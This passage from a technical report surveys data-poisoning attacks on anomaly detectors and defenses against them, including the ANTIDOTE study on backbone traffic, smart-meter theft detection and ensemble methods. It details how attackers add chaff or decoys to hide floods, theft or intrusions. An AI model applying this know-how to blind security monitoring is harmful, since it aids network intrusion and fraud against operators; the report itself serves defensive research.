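The false-positive rate fell during the attacks because a boundary that stretches to include the attack also takes in normal points that used to be outside it. An operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would think it had improved.

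Bhargava made similar estimates for two detectors that rely on density, DBSCAN and the local outlier factor (LOF), and checked them against the amount of poison needed to hide real anomalies in standard test sets. DBSCAN is a clustering method that accepts a point if enough others lie within a fixed radius. Neither detector fits a boundary with an allowance like ν, and a few poisoned points can be enough to hide an attack from either. If DBSCAN requires ten neighbours, ten poisoned points packed around the attack make it normal, whether the data set has a thousand events or a million. If LOF compares each point with its 20 nearest neighbours, about 20 poisoned points, evenly packed around the attack, give it the same density as its neighbours. For a one-class SVM, the number of copies that guarantees success grows with the training set.

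### Dropping the worst points

Points outside a one-class SVM's boundary have the greatest weight the cap allows. Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher (2013), in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, identified this as the reason outliers distort the boundary and adapted two remedies from SVMs trained on labelled data.

Their robust one-class SVM gives each point a fixed amount of free slack:

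minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − λD̂ᵢ,

where D̂ᵢ is the point's distance from the mean of the data in kernel space, scaled to a maximum of 1, and λ is a constant. Distant points get more slack, so they are less likely to hold the boundary in place. But ν disappears from the problem, and with it the limit on how many points can be outside. The cap on each weight also rises from 1/(νn) to 1, so a single point could in principle determine the boundary alone.

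The eta one-class SVM drops points outright. Each point has a switch ηᵢ that is 1 if the point counts and 0 if it does not:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + Σηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·φ(xᵢ)) subject to Σηᵢ ≥ βn.

With β = 0.95, the fit can ignore 5% of the data. The program first fits a boundary to all the points, then repeatedly keeps the βn points with the smallest violations and refits. This resembles the concentration steps of FAST-MCD, but it has only one start, which includes all the poison. If the poison pulls the first boundary around itself, the program may drop genuine points instead. Finding the best set of points to drop is NP-hard even for a one-class SVM without slack.

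Amer and colleagues tested both versions on four public data sets in which between 1.9% and 3.4% of the points were outliers. They trained and scored on the same unlabelled data, and measured the AUC:

| Data set | Standard | Robust | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Shuttle | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Breast cancer | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Satellite | 0.860 | 0.886 | 0.854 |

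They considered the eta version the most promising, but it improved on the standard SVM by at most 0.01 and did slightly worse on two of the four sets. The gain in speed was clearer. On the shuttle data, with 46,464 points, the number of support vectors fell from 21,374 to 5 for the robust version and 8 for the eta version. The outliers came from minority classes and nobody had placed them to move the boundary, so the experiment doesn't test either version against poisoning.

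Ramp loss is a close relative of the eta version. A standard one-class SVM charges a point in proportion to its shortfall, max(0, ρ − w·φ(x)), however large that is. Ramp loss stops charging at a limit τ:

min(τ, max(0, ρ − w·φ(x))).

Beyond the limit τ, a small move of the boundary doesn't change a point's penalty, so the point doesn't influence the fit. Hampel's ψ functions that return to zero likewise remove the influence of distant points on estimates of the centre. The eta version sets how many points the fit may ignore, whereas ramp loss sets how large a point's error must be for the fit to ignore it. An attacker can keep each poisoned point just below τ, where it still has full weight. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* lists modified losses among the main lines of work on one-class SVMs and SVDD, and finds that sensitivity to the settings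 remains a problem.

### Learning from suspected anomalies

Latent outlier exposure uses suspicious training points as examples of anomalies rather than just ignoring them. Qiu, Li and colleagues designed it for neural-network detectors (*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, 2022). One of their examples is a deep version of SVDD, in which a network *f* learns the features and *c* is a fixed centre. The loss for a normal point is ‖f(x) − c‖², which pulls the point towards the centre, and the loss for an anomaly is 1/‖f(x) − c‖², which pushes it away.

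The user supplies an assumed contamination fraction, written here as ε̂. Training then alternates between two steps on each small batch of data:

1. Rank the points by their normal loss minus their anomaly loss, and label the top fraction ε̂ as anomalies.
2. Adjust the network to reduce the normal loss on the remaining points and the anomaly loss on the labelled ones.

A "soft" version applies half of each loss to the labelled points as a hedge. After training, the detector scores new events using only the normal loss.

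Qiu and colleagues tested the method on images, tables and video. In one set of tests, they treated a single category of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as normal and drew 10% of the training data from other categories. Their main detector lost 4.4 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) when they ignored the contamination, 2.2 points when they deleted suspected anomalies, and 0.8 points with latent outlier exposure. The method also helped on most of the 30 tabular data sets. On a network intrusion data set, however, the hard version cut the same detector's F1 score from 98.4 to 89.1, while the soft version reached 98.6.

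In these tests, ε̂ was equal to the true fraction. In a separate study on CIFAR-10, an error of 5 percentage points in ε̂ reduced the hard version's performance by at most 1.4%, and both versions still did better than ignoring the contamination. This is reassuring for accidental contamination of this kind, but on surveillance video with 20% abnormal frames, the hard version had an AUC of only 59.6, compared with 76.0 for ignoring the contamination and 79.2 for the soft version. Qiu and colleagues warn that hard labels can cause overfitting when the method mistakes normal data for anomalies.

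An attacker could try to cause such mistakes with conspicuous decoys. The method always labels a fraction ε̂ of the data as anomalous, so the decoys could fill that quota while subtler poison was treated as normal. Qiu and colleagues did not test this. They contaminated their tabular data with anomalies from the test set, with random noise added, so the suspected anomalies were useful examples of what the detector would later face.

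### Nobody tells the defender ε

The user must set ν for the one-class SVM, β for the eta version and ε̂ for latent outlier exposure. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that the vast majority of robust models require the true contamination ratio, which security teams rarely know. The researchers therefore largely left the one-class SVM out of their comparison, along with two deep methods, one of which infers labels during training much as latent outlier exposure does.

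The outlier ratio is harder to estimate when outliers come from an attacker than when they come from accidental errors. An operator might learn from experience that 1% of sensor readings are faulty and set ν accordingly, but an attacker can send nothing for months and then poison 5% of one week's data. The operator may also be unable to estimate the ratio from the data alone, since 12 unusual intervals could come from a new backup schedule or from an attacker's chaff.

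The "contamination" setting in common software adds to the confusion. In scikit-learn's isolation forest, it sets the alarm threshold after the program has built its trees of random splits, so that the chosen fraction of the training data scores as anomalous. It does not affect the trees themselves. The elliptic envelope works the same way, and a separate setting controls the size of the subset it fits. Changing "contamination" therefore moves the detector along the same ROC curve and leaves the AUC unchanged, whereas changing ν refits the boundary and can change how events rank. Even setting "contamination" to the exact fraction of poisoned data does not remove the poison's effect on an isolation forest's trees.

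Masakuna and colleagues write that isolation forest and LOF estimate the contamination ratio internally if the user does not supply it. In scikit-learn, however, the automatic option applies a fixed cut-off to the score and does not estimate how much of the data is bad.

Their own solution cleans the data before training. They train an autoencoder for only ten rounds and record how closely its output matches each data point after each round. Anomalies tend to have more erratic records, so an isolation forest picks out the unusual records and the program deletes the corresponding points. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, cleaning raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal data. The user doesn't have to supply a contamination ratio, but the program assumes that anomalies are rare. It also removed points from uncontaminated data, and it stopped working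 well when contamination was high.

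## A controlled poisoning test on backbone traffic

A detector built on the median and the MAD doesn't need an estimate of the contamination fraction, because neither statistic breaks down at any fraction below one half. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, built such a detector for backbone traffic, poisoned its training data and counted the floods it missed. The robust detectors described so far were trained on clean data or data with stray anomalies, not on data an attacker had manipulated.

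### The network and the floods

The traffic came from Abilene, the US academic backbone on which Lakhina and colleagues had tested the original PCA-subspace detector. In 2004 the network had 12 sites and therefore 144 origin-destination flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same site. The detector used 54 link counts, two for each of the 15 links between sites (one per direction) and two for each site (its own incoming and outgoing traffic). Rubinstein and colleagues trained on one week in August 2004 and tested on the next.

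To simulate a denial-of-service attack, they replaced one flow's traffic in one interval of the test week with a fixed volume, 1.5 times the level that Lakhina and colleagues had treated as anomalous. They then recalculated the link counts and checked whether the detector raised an alarm. They repeated this for every flow in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals and calculated the FNR from the resulting 290,304 simulated attacks.

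The test estimated false-positive rates from intervals in which a flow stayed close to a smoothed forecast, leaving out the 1% with the largest deviations. The excluded intervals are the most likely to cause false alarms, so the true rates are probably higher for both detectors.

### How the three attackers chose their chaff

The attacker picks a flow to flood later and adds chaff to it during the training week. The uninformed attacker makes a random choice in each interval and adds either nothing or a fixed amount θ. The locally informed attacker can see the traffic x(t) on the link where the chaff enters the network, and sends

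a(t) = [max(0, x(t) − α)]^θ,

where α is typically the mean of the flow's traffic and θ now controls the intensity. This adds nothing in quiet intervals and the most in the busiest ones.

The globally informed attacker, who knows all present and future traffic, can also add chaff anywhere. Finding the chaff that hides the largest possible flood is too hard to solve exactly, so Rubinstein and colleagues solved an easier problem:

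maximize ‖(X + A)r‖ subject to A ≥ 0 and total chaff ≤ budget.

Here X holds the link counts (one row per interval), A holds the chaff, and *r* has a 1 for each link that the target flow crosses. The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally in all the normal directions, but real traffic doesn't vary this way.

The solutions put chaff only on the target flow's own links. At least under the simplified objective, this rules out poisoning a huge flow that dominates the principal components and then flooding a smaller flow that shares its links. The locally informed attacker already puts chaff only on the target flow's links, and lacks only the knowledge of when the other links are busy.

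The experiment measures chaff by how much it raises average traffic on the target flow's links. Each site's entry link carries 12 flows, so if these were equal in size, raising the link's traffic by 10% would mean increasing the target flow by 120%. An operator who measured flows directly would probably notice this increase, but the PCA-subspace detector works from link totals.

### Directions of largest MAD

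The defense, called ANTIDOTE, keeps the structure of the PCA-subspace detector but changes how it estimates the centre, the subspace and the threshold.

Training starts by subtracting the spatial median from every vector of link counts, instead of the mean. It then looks for the direction *w*, of length 1, along which the data have the largest rescaled MAD:

S(w) = 1.4826 × medianₜ |wᵀyₜ − medianₛ(wᵀyₛ)|.

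After finding that direction, the algorithm removes it from the data by replacing each *y* with y − (wᵀy)w, a step called deflation. It then searches the deflated data for the next direction, and stops when it has found all the directions for the normal subspace, four in the case of Abilene.

Ordinary PCA gets its directions from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but there is no such shortcut for the MAD. ANTIDOTE uses a search method called PCA-GRID, which Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira published in 2007:

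1. Start with any direction ŵ.
2. Take the axis eⱼ of one link and form the candidates cos φ · ŵ + sin φ · eⱼ, for evenly spaced angles φ between −90° and 90°. Rescale them to length 1, and keep the one with the largest MAD as the new ŵ.
3. Do the same for every other link in turn.
4. Halve the range of angles and go through all the links again, for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round searches a narrower neighbourhood of the best direction so far. An estimator of this kind has the same breakdown point as the measure of spread it maximizes, which is 50% for the MAD. As with FAST-MCD, the guarantee applies to the exact maximum, but the search only approximates it.

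A two-feature example shows the difference from PCA. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 10 and 2, so the leading direction lies along the first. An attacker adds 60 to the second feature in a random 5% of intervals. Its variance rises from 4 to 175, above the first feature's 100, so the leading direction of ordinary PCA turns by 90 degrees. The second feature's rescaled MAD rises only from 2 to about 2.1. Tilting slightly towards the second feature still increases the MAD a little, so the direction of largest MAD also turns, but only by about 12 degrees.

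### A threshold for heavier tails

The original detector set its threshold with the Q-statistic, which assumes normally distributed residuals. This gave a reasonable threshold for the residuals from ordinary PCA, but it vastly underestimated the spread of those from PCA-GRID and would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic. A likely reason is that PCA shifts its subspace towards the largest deviations and absorbs part of them, while PCA-GRID ignores them when it picks the subspace, which leaves them in the residual and gives it a longer tail.

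Rubinstein and colleagues therefore fitted a Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than a bell curve's, to the squared lengths of the residuals. If *c* is the median of those values, MAD is their median distance from *c* without rescaling, and β is the intended false-alarm probability, the threshold is

Q = c + b ln(1/(2β)), with b = MAD / ln 2.

For β = 0.1%, this puts the threshold about 9.0 MADs above the median, whereas a normal distribution fitted to the same median and MAD would put it at 4.6. Because *c* and *b* both come from medians, a few heavily poisoned intervals can't raise the threshold much. The Q-statistic lacks this protection, so chaff could hide a flood by raising the threshold even if the subspace did not change.

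### One week of poisoning

Without poisoning, ordinary PCA missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the target's links by 10%, it missed 28% against the locally informed attacker and 38% against the globally informed one. With about 30% chaff, the globally informed attacker could hide 90% of floods, although that much extra traffic might well reveal the poisoning. The uninformed attacker did the least damage.

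ANTIDOTE's false negative rate was about half of PCA's at any given level of chaff. Against the locally informed attacker at 10% chaff, it still missed roughly one flood in seven, almost four times as many as PCA missed without poisoning.

Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned each of the 144 flows separately with the locally informed method and averaged the resulting AUCs. ANTIDOTE's mean AUC was slightly below PCA's on clean data but higher at 5% chaff, and the gap widened as more chaff was added. By 20%, PCA was close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE's AUC was still fairly stable. Since the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, this gain must come from the better subspace, whereas the halved FNR could also be partly due to the new threshold.

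Averages can hide flows on which a defense makes detection worse. At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE had a higher AUC than PCA on most flows, often by a large margin. PCA did slightly better on some flows, but both detectors were close to perfect on those.

An attacker can easily hide traffic in some flows without any poisoning. For each unit of traffic added to a flow, the residual grows by ‖(I − PPᵀ)r‖, the length of *r* that remains after projecting out the normal subspace. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the residual rate and computed it for 24 separate weeks. With ordinary PCA, it was consistently low for the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, so even a large flood there would add little to the residual. With PCA-GRID, those two flows had high rates, like nearly all the others. One flow at the Washington site was moderately exposed with both methods.

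### Why random chaff still worked

The globally informed attacker was the most dangerous to PCA and the least dangerous to ANTIDOTE. The uninformed attacker's random chaff was at least as effective against ANTIDOTE as the informed attackers' schemes, but it did much less damage to ANTIDOTE than the informed attackers did to PCA.

Random chaff adds the same amount *h* to roughly half of all intervals. Along the target flow, the data then form two equal clusters a distance *h* apart, with the median between them and nearly every point about *h*/2 from it. For large *h*, the rescaled MAD is about 0.74*h* and the standard deviation is only 0.5*h*, so the robust measure reacts more strongly than the one it replaced. If the same chaff hit only 20% of the intervals, the standard deviation would be at least 0.4*h*, but the MAD would stay near 1.4 times its clean value however large *h* was.

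This is the alteration model from the start of the report. With half of the intervals contaminated, the 50% breakdown point offers no protection. The attacker doesn't need to see any traffic.

### Raising the chaff week by week

The multi-week experiment tested the Boiling Frog method. Each week, the operator deleted every interval that the current detector had flagged in the previous week's data, then retrained on the rest. The attacker used the locally informed method and increased the chaff so that average traffic on the target's links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

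| Weekly growth | FNR of PCA | FNR of ANTIDOTE | Chaff rejected by PCA | Chaff rejected by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9% |
| 2% | Above 50% after ten weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within weeks, then falls | About 5% | Increases over time |
| 15% | Above 70% after three weeks | Peaks within weeks, then falls | High at first, about 5% after a month | Increases to most of it |

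The fastest schedule shows how PCA fails. PCA rejected much of the chaff at first, but the rest distorted the next model, which rejected less. By contrast, ANTIDOTE's subspace moved so little that the growing chaff became more and more conspicuous, and within weeks ANTIDOTE was deleting enough of it to make the attack less successful.

On the two slowest schedules, both detectors left more than 90% of the chaff in the training data. ANTIDOTE's advantage there came mostly from tolerating the chaff, since it rejected hardly any more than PCA did. Its FNR also kept rising slowly, though it seemed to level off eventually.

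To hide half of all floods, an attacker must increase traffic by 18% in a single week or by 5% a week for three weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues stress how little traffic the slower attack needs, but 5% a week compounds to 16% after three weeks, not much less than 18%. The slower attack's main advantage is that no single week's increase stands out.

The multi-week traffic was synthetic. The team fitted daily and weekly cycles to each Abilene flow, added random noise and occasional surges, and kept the pattern the same from week to week. They needed synthetic traffic because the real traffic changed so much that PCA often performed poorly a week later even without an attack. Stable traffic suits both detectors, but on a real network an operator would have to separate slow poisoning from legitimate growth, and the experiment doesn't show how well ANTIDOTE would do that. Rubinstein's *Secure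 Learning and Learning for Security* covers the multi-week attack at greater length.

### How hard was the test?

The team chose the two test weeks because PCA missed the fewest floods in them, so its 3.67% miss rate is a best case. This makes ANTIDOTE's similar performance on clean data more impressive, but it may also exaggerate how much damage poisoning would do in an ordinary week, when PCA would already miss more floods.

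The test favoured ANTIDOTE in other ways. The team tried several projection-pursuit methods and kept PCA-GRID because it resisted their attacks best, and this selection makes the results slightly optimistic. More seriously, they had designed the chaff to defeat PCA. Chaff concentrated in the busiest intervals does the most damage to PCA, but most of it has little effect on a median. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would look for chaff that raises the MAD, and the success of random chaff suggests where to start. Rubinstein and colleagues thought it unlikely that any poisoning could ruin their detector completely, but they left the worst-case attack as an open question.

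All the single-week results also come from one network and one pair of weeks, with floods of a single size. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) presents the work again as a book chapter, but members of the original team helped write it, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Electricity theft and smart meters

Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh ran a more recent test, described in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2022), on three years of hourly electricity meter readings from 200 homes. They trained on data from 2014 and 2015, tuned their settings on the first three months of 2016 and tested on the rest of that year.

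Their detector looks for coordinated false readings, such as meters that under-report so that the owners pay less. Each day it divides the harmonic mean of the readings by the arithmetic mean, after a transformation that makes the ratio more stable. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to small values. If four homes each report 2 kW, the ratio is 1, but if one reports 0.5 kW instead, the ratio falls to 0.70.

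The detector expects the ratio to stay within a band around its average for that time of year. It keeps a running total of recent departures from the band, and raises an alarm when the total goes above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Each threshold is a single number fitted to the totals in the training data, so choosing it amounts to estimating a centre, and the loss function determines how much an extreme total can move it. Squared error gives extreme totals the most influence. The Huber loss limits each one's influence to a constant. The Cauchy loss,

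β² ln(1 + s²/β²),

where *s* is the distance between a total and the threshold, goes further. Its slope rises until *s* reaches β and then falls back towards zero, much like the ψ functions that Hampel preferred. The β here is a scale setting, unrelated to the false-alarm probability above.

In the main attack, between 20% and 70% of the meters under-reported power use by an average of 50 to 300 watts each from April to June 2014, about an eighth of the training period. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then assumed a thief who knows the trained thresholds and steals as much as possible without crossing them, and calculated the cost to the utility. For example, stealing 100 watts through each of 120 meters for 90 days would cost it about $3,110. This is a tougher test than ANTIDOTE's fixed floods because the later theft adapts to each detector, although the random poison does not.

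Undetected theft cost the same or less with the Cauchy loss than with the other losses, at every strength and scale of attack shown. The Cauchy loss also did best in a second attack, in which an insider with access to the stored totals altered between 4 and 40 of them. The insider chose the totals where the loss had the steepest slope and shifted each by the same amount. A better-optimized attack might do more damage.

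The drawback was false alarms. The table gives the average number of days between them, both after clean training and after the meter-level attack. The weighted versions penalize errors on one side of the threshold more than errors on the other.

| Loss function | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, weighted | 364 | 334 |
| Squared error, weighted | 364 | 365 |
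| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 | 253 |
| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 | 115 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues assign a value of 364 when a detector raises only one false alarm in the test period. The Cauchy loss discounts all extreme totals, including those from unusual but honest behaviour, so its thresholds are tighter and such behaviour sets off more alarms later. A utility may still accept one false alarm every six weeks, especially since the detector makes only one decision a day.

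With the Cauchy loss, false alarms became rarer after poisoning because the poison had widened the thresholds and less normal behaviour crossed them. Bhargava found the same with one-class SVMs, for a similar reason. The robust loss reduced the effect of the poison but didn't remove it.

Some of the poisoning takes effect before the robust step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that under-reporting widened both thresholds, although it lowers the ratio and would be expected to move only the lower one. The expected ratio for each day is an average over both training years, so poisoning the spring of 2014 lowers that average and makes the unpoisoned readings from the spring of 2015 look too high. The band still depends on an ordinary average and a standard deviation, and a robust loss at the final step can't undo the poisoning's effect on them. ANTIDOTE, by comparison, replaces the estimates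 at every stage of training.

Two members of the team, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), then looked for a loss with fewer false alarms. In *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, they tried Tukey's biweight, which completely ignores errors beyond a cut-off, and replaced the average loss over the training data with the harmonic mean of the losses. They poisoned between two and six months of the two-year training period and did not clean the data. The new method had the lowest cost of undetected theft for every duration of poisoning. With clean training data, it went 241 days between false alarms, compared with 234 for Huber and 117 for Cauchy.

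These results are good, but the explanation for them is weak. The method picks the threshold that maximizes the harmonic mean of the losses. Tukey's loss is constant beyond its cut-off, so any candidate further than the cut-off from every training total gets the maximum score. The cut-off was 0.0009, while the thresholds in one example were around −0.2 to −0.3, so many candidates could tie. The chosen threshold may then depend on how the search breaks ties.

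Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, returned to the original losses and offered a proof that Cauchy resists poisoning better than Huber. The proof shows that the Cauchy loss is never steeper than the Huber loss for the same β. But multiplying a loss by a constant changes its slope without changing the threshold it selects, so the proof doesn't show which threshold the poison would move further. They still recommended the weighted Huber loss. They reasoned that most training periods contain no poison, so a utility would face Cauchy's extra false alarms far more often than it would benefit from the protection.

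## Bagging, random subspaces and voting ensembles

An ensemble trains many detectors on different parts of the data, in the hope that the poison will leave most of them unaffected. Each detector uses an ordinary learning method, whereas robust estimators and outlier allowances change how a detector learns.

### How often a random sample misses the poison

If a fraction ε of the training data is poison, *m* random draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. At 1% contamination, a sample of 50 points is clean with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, but for a sample of 256 the probability is only about 0.08. Standard bagging draws as many points as the training set contains, with replacement. With 1,000 training points and the same 1% contamination, only about one bootstrap sample in 23,000 is free of poison.

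Small samples don't help by themselves, because on average a fraction ε of each sample is still poisoned. The rule for combining the detectors matters as much as the sample size. Suppose the attacker has raised five of the hundred readings to 180, and many copies of the single-link detector each train on random draws from those hundred. Each copy sets its threshold three standard deviations above the mean of its own draws.

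| Draws per detector | Clean samples | Average threshold | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 156 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 163 | 164 |

A majority vote is equivalent to using the median of the detectors' thresholds, since more than half of the detectors raise an alarm exactly when the reading is above that median. With ten draws per detector, a vote catches the flood at 150 while an averaged threshold misses it, but with a hundred draws both miss it.

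Most samples can be expected to be clean, meaning free of poisoned points, only if each has at most about 0.69/ε points, where ε is the contaminated fraction of the training data. That limit is 68 points at 1% contamination and 13 at 5%. With too few detectors, those trained on poisoned samples can still form a majority by chance. At 1% contamination, 101 detectors trained on 50 points each have about a 98% chance of a clean majority. Thirteen readings are enough to estimate a rough mean and standard deviation for one link, but an ordinary covariance matrix for 41 links needs at least 42 points to be invertible.

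*Microbagging Estimators* (Nelson, Biggio and Laskov, 2011) takes bagging to its limit by using samples of two points. Its classifier combines the maximum-margin boundaries between all pairs of training points. At 5% contamination, 90% of random pairs are clean. The method is for classification, so it doesn't carry over directly to a detector that learns only from unlabelled traffic.

### Poison as an outlier

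Full bootstrap samples can still limit the effect of a single extreme point. Any given point is absent from about 37% of them, so a point that would dominate a fit to the whole data set can dominate at most about 63% of the bagged fits. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned points are a kind of outlier and that bagging should therefore work against them. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and an intrusion detector for web traffic, and considered it a very promising defense, though they called the results preliminary.

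The analogy with outliers is weaker when an attacker sends several copies of the same point. If there are three copies, a bootstrap sample omits all of them about 5% of the time, and if there are five, 0.7% of the time. Even a single poisoned point appears in most bootstrap samples, so a vote among the detectors can't be relied on to remove its effect.

Weighted bagging draws unusual points less often. Biggio and colleagues cited earlier evidence that this makes bagging better at reducing the influence of outliers. The defender can measure how unusual a point is by estimating the density of the data around it. In the single-link example, suppose the density estimate spreads each reading over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The readings at 180 then get about a fifth of the average weight of the genuine readings, and the share of draws that land on 180 falls from 5% to 1%.

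But the density estimate uses the poisoned data too. If 15% of the readings are at 180, weighting reduces their share of the draws only to about 10%. If they make up more than roughly 21% of the readings, weighting increases their share, because identical readings form a denser group than the genuine ones. An attacker can therefore weaken this defense by clustering the poisoned readings tightly.

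### Small samples in an isolation forest

The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, builds each tree from a small random sample, usually 256 points. The program picks a random feature and a random value within that feature's range, splits the points there, and does the same to each part. It stops when every point is alone or the tree is eight splits deep. Unusual points tend to end up alone after a few splits.

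An event's score is 2^(−h/c), where *h* is the average number of splits on its path across all the trees, and *c* is the number expected in a random tree with the same sample size. For 256 points, *c* is 10.2. Scores close to 1 indicate anomalies, and ordinary events score around 0.5 or lower.

At 1% contamination, only 8% of the samples are clean, so there are too few clean trees to protect the forest. Small samples still help because they contain fewer copies of a planned attack. The splits needed to tell those copies apart add to the attack's path length, which makes it look more normal. The table assumes 10,000 training points and a clump of copies that three splits separate from everything else. It uses the standard correction for groups that the tree leaves unsplit.

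| Copies of the attack | Score, 256 points per tree | Score, all 10,000 points per tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 100 (1%) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 500 (5%) | 0.61 | 0.56 |

With small samples, a hundred copies of the attack do little to hide it, but five hundred bring its score much closer to that of ordinary traffic. The forest averages over trees instead of voting, so every tree that contains copies lowers the score.

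### Random subspaces and evasion

The random subspace method trains each model on all the training points but only a random subset of the features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, compared it with bagging on spam filters. The simulated spammer changed only the messages that the trained filter had to classify, not the training emails, so the experiments did not test poisoning.

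The spam filters that Biggio and colleagues studied add up a weight for each word in a message. If a few words carry most of the weight, a spammer only has to add or misspell those. An ensemble may spread the weight more evenly, because some of its models are trained without the most informative words or examples. Biggio and colleagues trained on 20,000 emails, tested on the next 20,000, and combined 5, 10 or 20 models. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, which is at most 0.1.

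Without an attack, logistic regression scored 0.0994 alone and 0.0996 or 0.0997 in an ensemble. A spammer who knew the weights could lower the score to 0.08 in either case by changing fewer than 20 words, while one who chose words at random had to change more than 400. Against the fully informed spammer, bagging always improved the text filters somewhat. Random subspaces slightly improved logistic regression in most settings but never helped the SVM.

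The order was reversed on SpamAssassin, a filter that combines hundreds of yes-or-no tests. Nine of its tests come from a built-in text classifier and separate spam from legitimate mail far better than the others, so a single model puts most of its weight on them. Random subspaces forced some models to use other tests, which made the ensemble harder to evade, whereas bagging made little difference. The most evenly weighted SVM ensemble was slightly less accurate than a single SVM on unmanipulated mail, scoring 0.0968 against 0.0983.

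Random subspaces have a drawback on a backbone network that they don't have in spam filtering. Suppose chaff along one flow affects three of 41 links. A detector trained on eight random links avoids all three with probability 51%, so a narrow majority of such detectors would be free of chaff. But those detectors can't detect a later flood along the same flow, because it crosses the same three links. Random subspaces protect against poison only if the later attack also affects features that the poison didn't touch.

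### One-class SVM ensembles for network packets

In 2006, Perdisci, Gu and Lee designed an intrusion detector that combines several one-class SVMs, each of which measures how often pairs of bytes occur a particular distance apart in a packet. Perdisci and other colleagues developed the design further in McPAD, published in 2009. Both detectors were designed to counter evasion, in which an attacker pads or rewrites a malicious packet until its byte frequencies look normal. To evade the ensemble, the packet has to look normal at several distances at once. *HMMpayl*, by Ariu, Tronci and Giacinto, also uses an ensemble partly to make evasion harder, but with hidden Markov models instead of SVMs.

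An ensemble can resist evasion and still be vulnerable to poisoning. The SVMs in these designs use different features but train on the same packets, so every poisoned packet reaches all of them.

In 2010, Biggio and colleagues found that nobody had produced clear evidence, even for evasion, for the common argument that an attacker must fool several models instead of one. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) reports a counterexample from biometrics, a simulated system that combined face and fingerprint match scores and wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. A perfect copy of the face alone raised that to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. These attacks worked because a very good score on one match could make up for a poor score on the other.

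The same work includes a real poisoning test of a single one-class SVM, using web-server packets from the data that Perdisci, Gu and Lee used. The features were the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values, and the training set began with 20,000 normal packets. The simulated attacker added points to it with the same byte frequencies as the 205 malicious packets in the test set. A real attacker could do this without launching an intrusion, because shuffling a packet's bytes makes it harmless but doesn't change the byte frequencies.

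With a narrow Gaussian kernel, performance collapsed quickly, and at about 1% poison it was already worse than with a wide kernel. With the wide kernel, performance did not begin to decline until poison exceeded 30%, and then only very slightly. This agrees with the earlier calculation that copies of an attack are easier to hide when the kernel is narrow.

The result for the wide kernel is less reassuring because it was again measured by the area under part of the ROC curve, which does not depend on the detector's own threshold. The SVM's ν was 0.01, so at most 1% of the training points could lie outside the boundary. If 30% of the training points were poison, at least 29 in 30 poison points had to lie inside it. The test attacks had the same byte frequencies as the poison, so the detector would have missed about 97% of them at its own threshold. An operator could recover the lost detections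 only by moving the threshold.

Counting pairs of bytes would at least defeat the shuffling trick, because shuffling changes which bytes occur together. An attacker would need harmless packets that preserve the pair frequencies too.

### Votes that come with a proof

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to prove that a given number of poisoned points cannot change a prediction. Their method has three steps:

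1. Compute a hash of each training point, which is a number from 1 to *k* that depends only on the point itself, and place the point in the partition with that number.
2. Train one model on each partition, using a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. Classify each new event by majority vote.

Adding or removing a training point changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote, because the hash assigns each point independently of the others. If the program instead assigned points to partitions in rotation, one extra point near the start would shift every later point into a different partition.

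Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to raise an alarm. Each poisoned point can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine poisoned points, whatever they contain, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the alarm still sounds. A tenth could produce a tie, which a fixed rule would decide. In general, a lead of *L* votes withstands at least ⌊(L − 1)/2⌋ additions or removals. An altered point may land in a different partition, so each alteration counts as one removal and one addition. The same vote therefore withstands only four alterations.

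*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors in intrusion detectors using only 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. A vote of 36 to 14 would withstand ten added records.

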